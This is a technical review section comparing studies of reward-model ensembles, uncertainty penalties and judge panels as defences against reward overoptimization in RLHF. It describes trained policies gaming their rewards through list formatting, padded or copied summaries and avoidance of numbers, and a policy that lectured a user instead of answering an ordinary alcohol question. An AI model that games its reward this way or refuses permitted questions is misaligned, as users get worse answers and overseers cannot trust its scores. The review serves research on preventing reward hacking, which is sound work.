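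## What experiments with ensembles and conservative objectives found

How much cautious scoring helps depends on whether training exploits errors that vary between reward models or errors they all share, and only experiments can show which. Two studies from 2023 seem to conflict. One reported that cautious scoring "practically eliminates overoptimization", while the other found that ensembles reduce it but leave some exploits untouched.

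### Simulated raters

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model in place of people, here with 7 billion parameters. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the response that the gold model scored higher was labeled as preferred. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They trained five reward models on the same labels, in most experiments with 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

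"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared single reward models with three rules for combining the scores of five: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% without label noise. With label noise the gain was about 75%, although the figure in the abstract is up to 70%. There was no overoptimization with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but there was with the mean when labels were noisy.

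Percentages of a reward score depend on where the scale puts its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the final policy beat policies that used a single reward model of the same size, with 25% label noise:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
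| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging the ensemble's scores brought most of the benefit. The variance penalty mattered more in PPO, where it added 7 to 8 points beyond what averaging achieved.

Without a KL penalty, the conservative ensemble objectives reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to stop it, with no notable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement that training could have brought.

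With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. The penalty kept the policy away from responses the models disagreed about.

Training on an ensemble with a conservative objective did not prevent factual errors in the sample answers. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on one reward model produced a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The two policies trained with conservative objectives repeated themselves less and gave the right airport. But one put it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably don't encode the distance, so five of them can easily give similar scores to an answer that gets it wrong.

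### Human raters

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing conversations as an assistant. In a third task, a reward model scored news summaries for consistency with the original articles. For each task, they used 25 reward models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They grouped these into ensembles of five, either pretraining ensembles, whose members came from separate pretraining runs, or fine-tuning ensembles, whose members shared one run. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same human data.

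With the largest reward models, the summary with the highest mean score from a pretraining ensemble, out of 64 candidates, beat the starting policy's summary 90.0% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Separate pretraining helps because models from the same pretraining run tend to overrate the same responses. An average summary scored 0.67. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.88. Models with the same pretraining scored that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored it 2.35. Checking the summary with models from the same run would therefore have revealed slightly less than half of the overestimate that models from other runs revealed.

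Conservative objectives added little in this study. With the largest pretraining ensembles, using the mean score won 90.0% of comparisons on summaries, the mean minus the standard deviation won 89.5%, and the lowest score won 88.3%. For assistant conversations, the figures were 81.6%, 79.7% and 79.2%, in the same order. With the smallest reward models, however, subtracting the standard deviation beat the mean on summaries, 73.1% to 72.1%.

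Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n and caused more damage. The table gives the judge's average reward for assistant responses after PPO with the smallest reward models:

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
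| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

As the penalty weakened, the reward from a single model collapsed. With the pretraining ensemble, the reward peaked higher and at a weaker penalty, but then it fell too. Subtracting the standard deviation made the fall steeper. Larger reward models did better under weak penalties. With 3 billion parameters, the pretraining ensemble's reward was still rising at a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the weakest tested, while the single model's had begun to fall.

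### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the policies wrote. In the human data for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After PPO, policies trained on three of the five reward models wrote lists about half the time, as did the policy trained on the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original. Raters had slightly favoured longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which makes it easier to avoid numerical errors.

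Averaging did not prevent any of this, because the reward models in the ensemble agreed with one another. The researchers point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward those distant responses, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

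A later test with larger models supports the same conclusion. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and judged the results with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The policy still overoptimized against ensembles of four reward models, both when it was trained on the lowest score and when a variance penalty was used. However, the study treats the KL penalty as a separate baseline, and Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimization in PPO only by combining an ensemble with a KL penalty. The study was also comparing the ensembles with a method of its own.

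That method measures distance from the training data instead of disagreement. The reward model keeps the part of the network that predicts the next token and learns which tokens are plausible in the responses it was trained to score. If the policy chooses a token outside the plausible range, training gives that choice the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other choices unchanged. Reward models agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs whose responses stayed inside this range, but on only 58.1% of pairs whose responses did not. The method reached the highest gold reward at all three reward model sizes.

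Models in a more varied ensemble may still make the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that using different random seeds or models does not guarantee different errors once optimization begins. In its own experiment with three seeds, using ensemble disagreement to choose what to label did not help, as Gleave and Irving had found in 2022. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that errors can transfer even between judges from different model families. It also cites language model judges that rewarded responses containing only punctuation.

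### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the cautious policies of Coste and colleagues also overoptimized when trained using PPO without a KL penalty. Several design differences could explain the remaining disagreement.

The labels are probably the most important. Reversing a random quarter of them favours no particular style of answer, so it gives a policy no consistent weakness to exploit. Human labellers can make consistent errors, such as preferring longer answers. The gold model also defined quality in the simulated setting, so if it overrated long answers, a policy that learned to write them would have counted as improved.

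The source of diversity does not by itself explain why the two studies' results differ. Coste and colleagues used fine-tuning ensembles, the kind that worked less well for Eisenstein and colleagues, but reported more success. Their main reward models had only a fifth as many parameters as the smallest in the other study. If chance affects small models more, an ensemble has more error to correct. That would fit the finding that caution helped a little on summaries with the smallest reward models. But ensembles of 1.3-billion-parameter models also did well against single models, so size can't be the whole explanation.

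The two teams also measured overoptimization differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score over a training run of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence at each KL coefficient. They argue that a policy partway through training may not have the highest reward possible at its distance from the starting policy, so its score can understate how much a policy could exploit the reward model at that distance. One of Coste and colleagues' runs continued for 10,000 steps and stayed stable, which partly answers this concern. A gold score also can't show that a policy has begun to answer everything with lists if the gold model gives lists high scores.

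### A reward model that outputs its own spread

More recent studies replace the ensemble with a single model that estimates uncertainty. Sun and colleagues tested their probabilistic reward model, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation, in PPO. They measure a response's uncertainty $u$ by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier responses. The overlap of two distributions is

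$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right),$$

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The policy trains on $\mu - 10u$.

Under this formula, a response that the reward model greatly overrates can receive a smaller penalty than an ordinary one, unless the model also gives it a large standard deviation. If all the earlier responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a new response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points. A response with a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.04 and loses only 0.4 points.

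The method still worked better than the alternatives in the experiment. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on half of their preference data and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. A second reward model, trained on the other half, stood in for true quality. This measure of quality began to fall after about 1,500 steps with both a standard reward model and the multi-head model that Yan and colleagues had proposed. An ensemble of five reward models delayed the fall slightly, and the probabilistic model delayed it to about 3,000 steps.

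A delay alone could just mean that the policy was learning more slowly. *Rubric Dropout* addresses this by checking that the training reward also keeps rising. Here the probabilistic model also led to a higher peak, which slower learning would not explain. Users would notice the difference between the policies' answers. When asked how much alcohol a person can drink per day, the policy trained with the standard reward model lectured the user about why the question was inappropriate, while the policy trained with the probabilistic model gave guidance.

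Two details weaken the case that better uncertainty estimates caused the improvement. The estimates rose early in training but later fell, even though the policy eventually began to exploit the reward model. The judge was also trained on the same kind of data as the reward model it was used to check, so the two probably shared some errors.

### Reweighting advantages without a training test

Pan and colleagues aim to stop unreliable scores from dominating GRPO. They train a reward model to predict quantiles, use held-out ratings to adjust the width of its intervals, and treat that width as a measure of error. Each response's advantage becomes

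$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the response's error variance and μ is the ordinary mean of the group's scores. To estimate $s^2$, the variance of the true rewards, they subtract the average error variance from the variance of the scores.

Their example of a request for a brief tip, in which a long, unreliable answer outscored a short, useful one, shows what this does. Suppose the other two answers scored 4 each, and the errors have a standard deviation of 12 for the long answer and 1 for the rest:

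| | Short, useful answer | Long answer | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Ordinary advantage | −0.15 | +1.68 | −0.76 |
| Reweighted advantage | −0.34 | +0.18 | −1.72 |

The long answer loses almost 90% of its influence, but it is still the only one that training makes more likely, because its score still counts fully toward the group mean of 9. Weighting the mean by reliability too would lower it to about 5.4 and give the useful answer a positive advantage.

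The paper's abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, but all the paper's results concern predictions on fixed datasets. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, the predictions explained 54% of the variation in ratings among the half of responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The best competing method reached 53%, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 36% for a random half. On two other datasets, the method improved on the best competitor by two to three percentage points. These results show that the uncertainty estimates identify reliable scores on ordinary responses. The researchers leave tests in reinforcement learning to future work and warn that a large shift in the policy's responses could make the uncertainty intervals less reliable.

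### Discounting uncertain rewards in small simulations

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* trained policies in grid worlds and robot simulations, but did not test language models. In the smallest grid, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal and 4 points each time it visited a trap, although the trap harmed the true objective. The agent had five estimates of each action's value and ratings from three simulated annotators. It divided the average value by a number that grew with disagreement among the estimates and among the annotators.

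An ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode, and the discounting agent almost never did. An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't act on them still made 13.5 visits. Discounting only for disagreement among the value estimates reduced visits to 4, and discounting only for disagreement among the annotators reduced them to 9. In a larger grid with three traps, visits fell by 93.6%.

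These figures show that discounting can work when disagreement occurs where the reward is wrong. The experiment ensured this by having one simulated annotator give erratic ratings specifically to the traps. Real training data is not set up this way, and disagreement would not have flagged the list-formatted answers, because all the reward models trained on human feedback favoured them.

The paper defines the alignment gap as the difference between observed and true return. The discounting agent had an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0, so its gap should be 13.1, but the paper gives 3.2. With the corrected figure, the gap is about 83% smaller than the ordinary agent's 77.6, rather than 95.9% smaller as the paper reports. Discounting by division also lowers a value only if the value is positive. Dividing −10 by 5 gives −2, so an uncertain action valued at −10 can score higher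 than one that is certainly worth −3.

In a simulated walking task, ordinary agents earned returns of up to about 350, while the discounting agent earned about 110. The paper counts this as a success because a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movements also earned about 110. Whether it was a success depends on how much of the ordinary agents' higher returns came from exploiting the simulator.

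### Panels of graders

Researchers have also tested ensembles in rubric-based training, where language models grade each response against written criteria. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges. The choice of judge alone substantially affected the results. A simple average of several judges' scores did not beat the best single judge, but averaging may still be useful because developers may not know in advance which judge is best.

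The paper's own method did beat every individual judge on two benchmarks, one of medical conversations and one of graduate-level science questions. It gives more weight to judges that are more confident, as measured by the probabilities they assign to each possible score. It also excludes the responses on which judges disagree most from the update. A variance penalty would lower the reward for these responses and push the policy away from them. Excluding them avoids pushing the policy in either direction, which makes sense if disagreement shows only that the grade is unreliable.

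A panel can still agree on a bad grade if its judges share a bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that language model judges may favour long, flattering or confident answers.

Graders that use the same rubric can share its errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a trained policy with its starting model, using strong judges that applied the rubric accurately. These judges preferred the trained policy under the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the starting model when they compared overall quality without it. The rubric gave credit for covering many points and did less to penalize padding, factual errors and irrelevant material. Adding more graders with the same rubric would not have corrected this.

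Agreement among a policy's own answers is an even weaker guide. Some training methods reward whichever answer the policy gives most often. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes cases in which prolonged training on this reward collapsed or led the policy to give template answers.

### Size, judges, tuning and cost

The policies in these language model experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The learned reward models they trained against had at most 8 billion, while NVIDIA has used a 235-billion-parameter model to compare responses. There is some evidence that the findings extend to larger models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the gap between reward models from the same and from different pretraining runs did not disappear as the models grew, but the largest they tested had only 3 billion parameters.

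The choice of judge probably made several results look better than they were. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on their preference data, as the judge. They found more overoptimization after reinforcement learning than they had with a judge trained on that data. Coste and colleagues used one gold model both to label the data and to judge the policies, and Sun and colleagues used a judge trained on the other half of the same data. Both studies may have missed errors that would have shown up with an independent judge.

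Developers would also find it harder to choose the settings outside a laboratory experiment. For PPO, Coste and colleagues picked the KL coefficient that gave each method its best final gold score, which requires a gold model. The variance weight mattered less, since a range of values worked about equally well, and four reward models did nearly as well as five. Sun and colleagues found their method more sensitive to its penalty weight. A weight of 10 worked well, but 0 gave only a slight advantage over the standard reward model, and 100 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. Ordinary validation offers little guidance, since in one best-of-n test the reward model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

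An ensemble should also be compared with one larger reward model that takes a similar amount of compute to run. None of the studies makes this its main comparison, but the results from Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough version. The table gives best-of-n win rates against the starting policy for single models and for pretraining ensembles scored by the mean:

| Task | Five models of 220 million | One of 770 million | Five models of 770 million | One of 3 billion |
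|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.1% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Assistant conversations | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

Each ensemble has more parameters in total than the single model it was compared with (1.1 billion against 770 million, and 3.85 billion against 3 billion). The single model still did better in three of the four comparisons, in one by a wide margin. So for best-of-n, much of an ensemble's advantage could come from using more parameters. The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the policies moved further and ensembles helped more.

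Coste and colleagues defend ensembles by arguing that fine-tuning several copies of an existing network takes relatively little compute, while a larger reward model may require new pretraining. That argument is weaker when larger pretrained networks are freely available, and it doesn't apply to pretraining ensembles, which need several pretraining runs. An ensemble does provide a measure of disagreement that a single large model lacks, but in the human-rated best-of-n tests, the rule that ignored this measure usually did best.
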